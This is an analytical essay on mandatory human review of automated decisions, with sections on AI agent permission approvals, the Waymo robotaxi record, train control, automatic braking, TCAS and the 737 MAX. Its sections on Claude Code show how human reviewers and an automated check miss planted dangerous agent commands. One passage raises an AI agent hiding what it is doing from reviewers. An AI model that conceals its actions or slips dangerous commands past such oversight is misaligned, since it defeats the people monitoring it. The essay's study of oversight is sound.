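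Patients might benefit from the software overall even if doctors lose some unaided skill. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. The loss of skill is a more serious problem for the argument that doctors make AI safer, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone is probably less likely to spot those that the software misses. In both studies of skill loss, the centres continued to perform some examinations without AI. The results are therefore weak evidence about reviewers who never do the task themselves, as may be true of people whose whole job is to check a machine's output.

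### Approving an AI agent's actions

A person who has to approve each step an AI agent takes faces both rare errors and a heavy workload. According to Anthropic, programmers have to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day in response to permission requests.

If an agent makes 200 requests a day and the user needs 30 seconds to examine each one properly, approvals take 100 minutes a day. Anthropic has put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, or four hours a day over five days, so the user would spend about 40% of that time on approvals. At three seconds per request, approvals take only ten minutes, but three seconds is hardly enough to work out which files a command would delete. At 1,000 requests a day, from one agent or several, 30 seconds each comes to more than eight hours.

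Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* earlier reported 93%. These rates don't prove that users aren't reading the requests, because most are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The planted commands and users' settings are better evidence. At some point, 62% of users have bypassed permission requests or told the program to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests bypassed. If a law forbade such settings, the users who now avoid the requests would have to answer all of them.

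Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

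Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary (on the loop). It argues that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively.

The figures support the first part of this argument better than the second. More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision, since Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic has not published a catch rate for people who monitor the agent this way, so theirs could be higher or lower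 than 13.6%.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells the agent, and says business customers who replaced most manual approvals with an automated check produced about 25% more code changes. It published the experiment with planted commands when it made that check the default for many customers, and reported that the check blocked 89% of the same commands. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak also write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but they were writing for Cursor, which sells a competing product.

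Still, Anthropic's published numbers can be assessed separately from its argument. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and human testers refused only 6 of those 116, or about 5%. In this experiment, a law requiring a person to approve whatever the check let through would have added very little safety. More careful reviewers could add more. Anthropic concedes that for someone who examines every action closely, the automated check is "arguably a regression".

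### Better-designed review

Defenders of mandates can reply that all this is evidence only against badly designed review, and that the law could require something better. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight works only if an organisation deliberately assigns people to it, trains them, and gives them the time and means to intervene. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Faas and colleagues cite a similar account by Sterz and colleagues, in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. Tiredness can undermine that control. The AI Act requires competence, training and authority, which address power and knowledge, but it is less specific about tiredness and motivation. SB 947 doesn't limit how many cases a manager may review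 or set a minimum time for reviewing them.

Better design answers the critics only if it helps reviewers catch more errors without leading them to override too many more correct outputs. The remedy with the best evidence is to have reviewers judge the case before seeing the system's output. In experiments by Berger and colleagues, this only brought accuracy back to about the level of the AI alone, on average. It also doesn't suit every task. A programmer, for example, can't easily work out an agent's next command before the agent proposes it.

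Breaking a task into parts has shown some promise. Xu and colleagues had an AI divide difficult questions into smaller ones and ask people for help with those it was unsure about. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long documents and 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. Detection of deception did not improve. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. If so, the method may fail when a reviewer needs to catch an AI agent that hides what it is doing.

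The evidence for explanations and confidence scores is weaker, even though the EDPS recommends both. Neither made a significant difference in the large meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment saw explanations with every recommendation and still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step explanations did help radiologists, but a legal duty to "explain" would not guarantee that format.

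An employer could also plant known errors among the real cases. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can measure how often reviewers catch errors, which would help a regulator find out whether they are examining the cases at all. It doesn't show that planted errors make people more alert, because the testers didn't know to expect them. Reviewers who did expect them might look harder, but they might also reject more correct outputs, so an employer would need to track both how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

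Limiting the number of cases per reviewer makes sense, since nobody can examine 1,000 requests a day for 30 seconds each. But even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, so a limit alone would not have made their review reliable. Regular practice without the system is a reasonable precaution against skill loss, and the results of Okumura and colleagues are consistent with it working. But the Polish doctors also continued to do some examinations unaided, and their detection rate still fell.

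For AI agents, the law could require approval only for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo. Anthropic recommends that people still personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on). It estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, 200 actions a day would produce one or two requests for approval, and the user could spend several minutes on each. The estimate is rough, because Anthropic had its own AI classify the actions and often couldn't see the wider system around them.

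People seem to pay more attention to larger and less frequent decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But some of those rejections probably come from people who just want the work done differently, and Anthropic didn't plant dangerous plans to see how many of them users would catch.

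## What is lost by waiting for a person

Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake takes time, and people may be harmed while they wait. Critics who cite delay often treat three problems as one: the seconds or minutes a person needs to examine a decision, the queue that builds up when there are too few reviewers, and the years that a legal requirement may keep a safer system out of use. A company can shorten the queue by hiring more reviewers, but a person would still be too slow to approve an emergency stop.

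### Seconds within a decision

A driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit the child, who reported minor injuries. A car at that speed covers about 25 feet every second. If the car had needed a person's approval to brake, and that person had taken two seconds to decide, it would have travelled about another 50 feet without slowing.

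Automatic emergency braking is useful because it acts without waiting for anyone, and legislators don't ask for a person to approve it first. In Santa Monica, the Waymo car handled the urgent response itself, and a remote employee only called 911 afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

The time needed for one review matters little in the decisions that SB 947 covers. Delaying a dismissal by an hour while the employer corroborates it rarely endangers anyone.

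### Queues

A review that takes about a minute can still delay a case by an hour if the reviewer is busy. Suppose one reviewer handles 50 cases an hour on average. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, the time each one needs also varies at random, and the reviewer takes them in order. The average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is then

1 / (cases handled per hour − cases arriving per hour)

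in hours. At 45 arrivals an hour that is one-fifth of an hour, or 12 minutes. At 49 it is a full hour, although the reviewer works no more slowly.

| Cases arriving per hour | Average time with one reviewer | Average time with two reviewers sharing the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.4 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 40 | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 45 | 12 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 49 | 60 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

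A second reviewer almost eliminates the wait, but at 49 arrivals an hour each reviewer is idle about half the time. An employer that wants to save money will be tempted to keep its reviewers busy, which makes the queue long.

These are long-run averages, and a sudden surge makes waits longer. If 100 cases arrive in one hour instead of the usual 45, a single reviewer ends that hour about 50 cases behind. Once arrivals return to normal, the reviewer reduces the backlog by only five cases an hour and needs about ten hours to catch up.

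On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the answer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that these requests far exceeded their usual volume from about 5 pm. Some cars waited at intersections, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service less than an hour later. Between noon and 11 pm, its 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Not all of these stops had to do with dark signals, and some were ordinary traffic delays.

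Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that the company had introduced the requests itself, "out of an abundance of caution," when its fleet was smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but one event affected so many of them at once that their requests arrived together. The cars also got in each other's way. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School pointed out that remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they deal with each car separately.

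Critics and defenders of mandates can both use this case. Waymo responded by setting up an alert for sudden increases in confirmation requests and by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they send fewer requests. A law that required confirmation at every dark signal would have ruled out that reduction. But Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. On that view, a company that relies on human confirmation has to plan for every car needing it at once, and a law could require such planning.

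### RAND's model of delayed deployment

The largest claims about lost lives concern systems that never reach the road. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Their model takes a user's assumptions about how much people drive, how quickly self-driving cars spread and improve, and how safe other cars become. It then compares road deaths with and without self-driving cars. In simplified form, if total driving stays the same, the lives saved in a year are

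road deaths without self-driving cars × share of miles they drive × how much safer they are

*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) puts American road deaths in 2024 at 39,345. If self-driving cars drove 10% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 390 lives a year. At 80% of the miles and 90% safer, they would save about 28,000. Early deployment therefore saves few lives at first, and most of the benefit depends on whether it makes the cars safer and more common sooner.

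RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040. Buyers then trust them more, so the cars reach the 80% share in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

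Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations of assumptions and found none in which waiting saved more lives in the long run. At best, waiting did about as well, if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. But trying many combinations can't show which one is realistic, and *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* states that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Kalra also warned that a backlash against one early crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, so she thought the best policy probably lay between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company and said he had no influence on the work.

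The RAND study is about how safe a car must be before people can buy it. A law that requires an operator aboard is different, because the car still drives and its developer still learns from it. RAND's figures apply to such a law only to the extent that paying for operators keeps the fleet small.

### Waymo's crash record

Researchers no longer have to rely entirely on assumptions about how safe driverless cars are. The most useful independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo publishes its own comparison, using methods its employees have described in peer-reviewed papers. It has also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on a study of insurance claims, which *Credibility-Weighted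 Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | What it counts for human drivers | Difference for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Crashes reported to the police | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
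| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Police-reported injury crashes, plus an estimate of unreported ones | 82% fewer injury crashes |

Companies must report even minor crashes, while many human drivers never call the police about them. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions of each incident and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes. The method relies on the companies' accounts and Waymo's own mileage figures, but it may understate Waymo's advantage because human drivers often fail to report crashes that they should.

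The results varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo's own page shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures differ partly because Waymo counts only crashes with injuries and adjusts the human crash rate for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, cite a study in which the human baseline crash rate for the company's San Francisco driving after the commercial launch was over 30% above the county's.

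Waymo does best at intersections. Its page lists 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, where human drivers would have had about 404. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano and other Waymo researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction in this type of crash. The improvement is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. An operator aboard could do little to prevent being hit from behind, unless the car had stopped without good reason.

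Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on the same streets. The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and it estimates that human drivers would have had 58.

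The human crash figures also include drivers who were drunk, tired or on their phones, so doing better than the average driver is easier than doing better than a sober, attentive one. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. No other American company has published enough mileage data for a similar calculation, and results for city taxis don't show how safe a driverless truck would be.

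Waymo's record also weakens RAND's assumption that large improvements depend on widespread use. Its cars achieved the 68% reduction over about 50 million driverless miles, or 0.0015% of the miles Americans drive in a year. However, that record comes from a few cities, and the project had begun in 2009.

### Failures that crash rates miss

A car can behave dangerously without hitting anyone. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Waymo cars that stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past while children could be getting on or off. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said the cars now did better than human drivers. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo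 issued a formal recall in December.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Austin had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

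In one of these incidents, a person made the mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This was in effect a false override, because the car had correctly stopped before the employee answered. An operator in the car would have had a better view, but five other vehicles also passed the bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about remote operators.

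In July 2026, NHTSA identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and demanded that their makers fix it (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) quotes officials who described cars driving through crime scenes or obstructing firefighters and paramedics. In September, an empty Waymo blocked a fire engine in Austin until a person intervened, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026). On 6 November, highway police near San Francisco were slowing traffic to clear debris when a Waymo tried to pass them, and they had to steer into its path (Police1, *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*).

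If a patient dies because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, crash statistics won't include the death. A person in the driver's seat would probably have helped in these incidents, because there was time to understand the situation and move the car. The incidents don't show that Waymo's cars do more harm than human drivers, who also block ambulances, and nobody has published comparable rates. A federal bill introduced in July 2026, which Waymo supports, would require a 24-hour hotline to the companies rather than a person in each car, and would let officials electronically close emergency scenes to driverless cars.

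### Does an operator requirement cost lives?

Critics who conclude from Waymo's record that a law requiring an operator aboard leads to more deaths have to show that driverless cars are safer on average than human drivers where they now operate. They also have to show that an operator would not make the cars meaningfully safer, and that the law would reduce the number of miles driverless cars drive.

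Let h be the harm per mile from human drivers, a the harm from driverless cars and o the harm from the same cars with an operator aboard. Suppose the law leaves a share k of the driverless miles in place, now with operators, and people drive the rest themselves. The law then increases total harm if

(1 − k)(h − a) > k(a − o)

Suppose human drivers cause 100 units of harm over a given distance and driverless cars cause 20, which is close to Waymo's own figure for injury crashes. If a human operator would halve the cars' harm to 10, a law requiring one does more harm than good when it shifts more than about 11% of the driverless miles to human drivers. If the cars are only 10% safer than human drivers and an operator again halves the harm, that threshold rises to about 82%. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger for a system with a very good record than for one that is barely safer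 than the average driver.

Researchers know little about how well human operators prevent crashes. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened under human supervision, but companies don't have to report how many miles they drive with a supervisor, so IIHS could not calculate a rate. It warned that people who supervise partly automated cars tire of the monotony and trust the technology too much. In an extreme case, the driver of the Uber test car in Tempe was watching television. Operators may still be useful around fire engines, even if they prevent few sudden crashes.

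The size of k depends on the law. A robotaxi with a paid operator aboard saves nothing on drivers' wages, so a company would have little reason to run a large fleet. A law requiring someone aboard would therefore plausibly prevent most of the miles. A law requiring remote staff would prevent far fewer, since Waymo already employs them. The calculation assumes that people would otherwise drive the missing miles, though some passengers would take a bus or stay at home. It also leaves out any harm from robotaxis blocking emergency crews.

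### When delay is the purpose

Defenders can reply that a mandate is sometimes meant to slow things down, because a pause leaves time to stop an irreversible action. Waiting is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it causes. If an AI agent is about to delete a company's only copy of its customer records, the company loses little by waiting ten minutes for approval, and a reviewer who looks afterwards can't restore the records.

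A pause helps only if someone uses it to check the decision. If an employee's dismissal sits in a manager's inbox for two days and the manager then approves it without reading it, the process is slower but no safer. A pause doesn't always need a reviewer. A system could announce a deletion a day in advance and go ahead unless someone objects. This would save a reviewer's time, but it wouldn't stop a mistaken deletion if nobody noticed the announcement.

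What happens during the wait matters as much as its length. A bank can hold a suspicious payment while someone checks it, and the money stays where it is. Stopping at a dark intersection is cautious for one car, but several cars stopped there together can block an ambulance. Before requiring approval, a legislator would need to know whether the system can wait safely.

Braking and steering decisions happen too fast for a person to usefully approve each one. When a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, someone has to respond within a minute or so, which remote staff can do if there are enough of them. Most decisions about dismissals, loans and benefits can wait hours or days, unless an applicant urgently needs the money. Bail is harder, because a defendant who waits for a judge usually waits in jail. A law could allow a system to release low-risk defendants immediately and require a judge only for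 detention.

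## Laws that require machines to overrule human operators

Some laws reverse the human-in-the-loop rule by requiring a machine to step in when a person makes a mistake or reacts too late, or by giving a machine's instruction priority over a person's. The United States has such laws for trains and cars, and international rules do the same for airliners. Critics of mandatory human review can fairly cite them as evidence that safety law doesn't always give a person the final say. But each law covers only a small part of the operator's job, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX showed the danger of software with this kind of power relying on bad data.

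### Positive train control

American railroads must use positive train control (PTC) on main lines with regular passenger service and on busy freight lines that carry chemicals toxic to inhale. PTC is meant to stop or slow a train before it hits another train, takes a curve too fast, enters a section where people are working, or runs through a switch set the wrong way.

In the version most freight railroads use, a computer in the locomotive holds a map of the track, including its slopes and speed limits. It works out the train's position from satellite signals and the turning of the wheels, and receives radio messages about signals, switches and how far the dispatcher has cleared the train to go. It then keeps recalculating the distance the train needs to stop. In simplified form, this is

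v × t + v² / (2 × (b − g × s))

where v is the train's speed, t the time before the brakes take hold, b the deceleration on level track, g the acceleration due to gravity and s the downhill slope. Suppose a train is travelling at 60 mph, its brakes need ten seconds to take hold, and they then slow it by 0.25 metres per second every second. It needs just over a mile to stop on level track and about 1.6 miles on a 1% downhill slope.

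The computer can work backwards from a red signal to find the highest safe speed at every point on the approach. These speeds form the braking curve. If the train is about to exceed it, the computer warns the engineer (the train driver). If the engineer doesn't slow down enough, the computer applies the brakes.

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on. Twenty-five people died and more than 100 were injured. The NTSB found that the engineer had been texting, most recently 22 seconds before the collision, and that the lack of positive train control (PTC) contributed to the accident. The Rail Safety Improvement Act, which made PTC mandatory, became law within five weeks of the collision.

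Congress gave the railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control (PTC). They had to equip locomotives and tracks, obtain radio frequencies, and make their systems work on one another's lines. In 2015, many warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals rather than operate illegally after the deadline. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress. In December 2017, an Amtrak train derailed near DuPont, Washington, after entering a 30 mph curve at about 78 mph on a line where PTC was not yet working, and three people died. The Federal Railroad Administration announced in December 2020 that PTC was running on all 57,536 miles of route that required it.

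The NTSB has counted more than 150 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented. They killed about 300 people, or roughly six a year, and injured more than 6,000. Such accidents are too rare for a few years of operation to show reliably how many PTC prevents. PTC also does little about trespassing and collisions at road crossings, which cause most deaths on American railways.

The strongest criticism of the law is its cost. In 2010, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that PTC would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years, depending on how heavily it discounted future spending, and bring safety benefits worth only $440 million to $674 million. It issued the rule anyway because Congress had ordered it to. If PTC prevented six deaths a year for 20 years, each life saved would cost around $80 million to $110 million, not counting the value of preventing injuries and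 damage. Supporters can reply that past averages understate the risk of a disaster involving toxic gas. In 2005, a train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a wrongly set switch and released chlorine that killed people in and around a nearby mill. But the benefits would have to be about 20 times larger to match the estimated cost.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent crash. It brakes if the driver hasn't, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. In 2021, the US Congress ordered a rule requiring AEB after years of research and continuing rear-end crashes and pedestrian deaths, rather than in response to any single accident.

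The road safety regulator NHTSA issued the resulting standard, FMVSS 127, in 2024. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* sets out the requirements, which cover new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. AEB must work at speeds up to about 90 mph when a crash with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and up to about 45 mph when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. On a test track, the car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also avoid a pedestrian dummy, including in the dark. Two further tests check that the car doesn't brake unnecessarily.

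Manufacturers may not install a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except on some police vehicles. A driver can still turn it off indirectly, for example by selecting a towing mode in which the manufacturer has decided AEB isn't safe. The system may also reduce its performance or shut down when it detects a fault, as long as it alerts the driver.

NHTSA estimated that the automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year, mostly for better software, and the lifetime benefits at 17 to 21 times the cost. For positive train control (PTC), the ratio is almost reversed, with costs far exceeding benefits. The difference is largely because rear-end crashes are common, with nearly 2.2 million in 2019, and because about 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 already had some form of AEB.

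The crash data also come from those earlier systems. NHTSA cites IIHS estimates that AEB cuts crashes into the back of other vehicles by 50%, and that the pedestrian version cuts pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. These estimates are good evidence that automatic braking helps, but they don't measure the effect of FMVSS 127, because no carmaker has to comply with it yet. The rule's benefits depend on how much better the systems it requires are than the ones drivers would have bought anyway.

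Carmakers installed most existing systems under a voluntary agreement. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers promised in 2016 to put AEB on at least 95% of their vehicles and finished doing so in 2026. The agreement required much less than the law does. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph. According to NHTSA, the vast majority of crashes that cause death, injury or property damage happen at speeds above 25 mph.

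### The dispute over unnecessary braking

Carmakers object that a system sensitive enough to pass the new tests will sometimes brake when nothing is there. They asked NHTSA for several changes, including allowing a manual off switch and light contact at up to about 6 mph. NHTSA made some technical changes but rejected these requests in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which has the same title as the original rule.

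NHTSA's case against allowing light contact was strongest for pedestrians. It calculated that a rule allowing such contact would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, three more serious ones and one more death each year. Volkswagen had data on the off switch from more than 30,000 European vehicles and 12 million trips. Drivers turned AEB off on fewer than 0.005% of those trips, which suggests that a switch would reduce safety only slightly, at least in Europe. NHTSA replied that American roads and drivers differ, but it had no data showing that Americans would use the switch more.

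The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, also simulated a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. It found that a car would have about 0.35 seconds to react, and argued that a human driver following behind could not react that fast. Such a short reaction time helps explain why a law would give this task to a machine, but it also means that the driver behind may have no time to compensate when the machine is wrong.

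NHTSA acknowledged that it couldn't measure how often unnecessary braking causes crashes, and assumed that the rate would stay the same as in existing cars. That assumption is open to doubt, because the two sides disagree about whether harder tests will raise the rate. Still, the rule's net benefits for each year's new vehicles are worth $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion over their lifetimes, and the US Department of Transportation values a life at $11.6 million. Extra unnecessary braking would have to do as much harm as at least 500 deaths to cancel out those benefits. This assumes that the cars perform as NHTSA expects.

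The regulator plans to deal with bad systems mainly through investigations and recalls, as it already does. In 2023, for example, it opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they braked with no obstacle ahead. Land Line's *NHTSA* adds that truckers have reported false braking caused by overpass shadows. A recall can fix a fault like this, but usually only after drivers have encountered it on the road.

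The Alliance challenged the standard in court in January 2025. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026, the regulator proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The extension is not final, though the headline of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests it is. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published in the Federal Register.

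In 2024, NHTSA argued that one inexpensive car came close to passing every test and that others were improving quickly. It now says the technology has progressed less than expected and that cars from the 2025 model year struggle at high speeds and in low light. It also worries that carmakers could not legally sell vehicles that fail, much as the railroads had warned that they would have to stop some trains. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, welcomed the proposal but called for substantial changes to the standard itself, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama as *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

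Safety campaigners consider the delay unnecessary. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking and that the industry had more than five years to prepare. If NHTSA's original estimate is right and no cars meet the standard early, the two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths over the lifetimes of the new vehicles affected. The number would be lower if many cars comply early, or if cars built to meet the standard by 2029 would have prevented fewer deaths than NHTSA estimated.

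### Collision avoidance in the air

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which monitors nearby aircraft independently of air traffic control. About once a second, it sends a radio signal to their transponders, which reply with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS uses the reply time to calculate the distance to each aircraft, then divides that distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left before they meet. At cruising altitude, it typically tells the pilots to act about 35 seconds before the closest approach. Two jets closing at 900 knots are then almost nine nautical miles apart.

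The instruction is always vertical, such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, the first to choose a direction sends a message that makes the other choose the opposite one. If they choose the same direction at the same time, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number switches. Unlike PTC, TCAS doesn't take control, and the pilots normally carry out the instruction themselves.

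In 1986, an Aeroméxico airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring large airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and other countries later adopted similar rules. But requiring the equipment did not settle whether a crew should follow TCAS or an air traffic controller when their instructions conflicted. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard nearly collided after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a controller.

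The same conflict was fatal on 1 July 2002. A Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point above Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone, and maintenance had disabled part of the system that should have warned him. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Russian crew received a TCAS command to climb, and the DHL crew received one to descend. The Russian crew kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about either TCAS command. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

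German investigators found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Russian crew had descended against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed incomplete and contradictory international rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

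This rule can be justified even if TCAS doesn't have better judgment than a controller in general, because TCAS has more up-to-date information about the risk of collision and coordinates with the other aircraft. That coordination helps only if both crews obey. At Überlingen, the DHL crew followed their TCAS instructions, which brought them closer to the other plane because its crew had not followed theirs.

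Mid-air collisions between airliners are so rare that researchers estimate the effect of TCAS mainly from simulations and near misses. Its drawbacks include the expense of equipment and pilot training, and sudden manoeuvres that turn out to have been unnecessary. TCAS also does not prevent every collision. In 2006, a business jet whose transponder was not working collided with a Gol airliner over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the airliner. TCAS stops issuing instructions to climb or descend near the ground, where a sudden manoeuvre could itself be dangerous. It therefore issued none before an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C., in January 2025, killing 67 people.

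### The 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle as certification rules demanded, though no law required the software itself. MCAS contributed to two crashes of the aircraft. When the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

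The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain raised it, but five seconds after he stopped, MCAS pushed it down again. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

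Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It assumed that pilots would treat any malfunction as a familiar problem with the tail controls and respond within about four seconds. A US House committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing thus relied on pilots to make a single-sensor design acceptable, but did not make sure that they could intervene in time.

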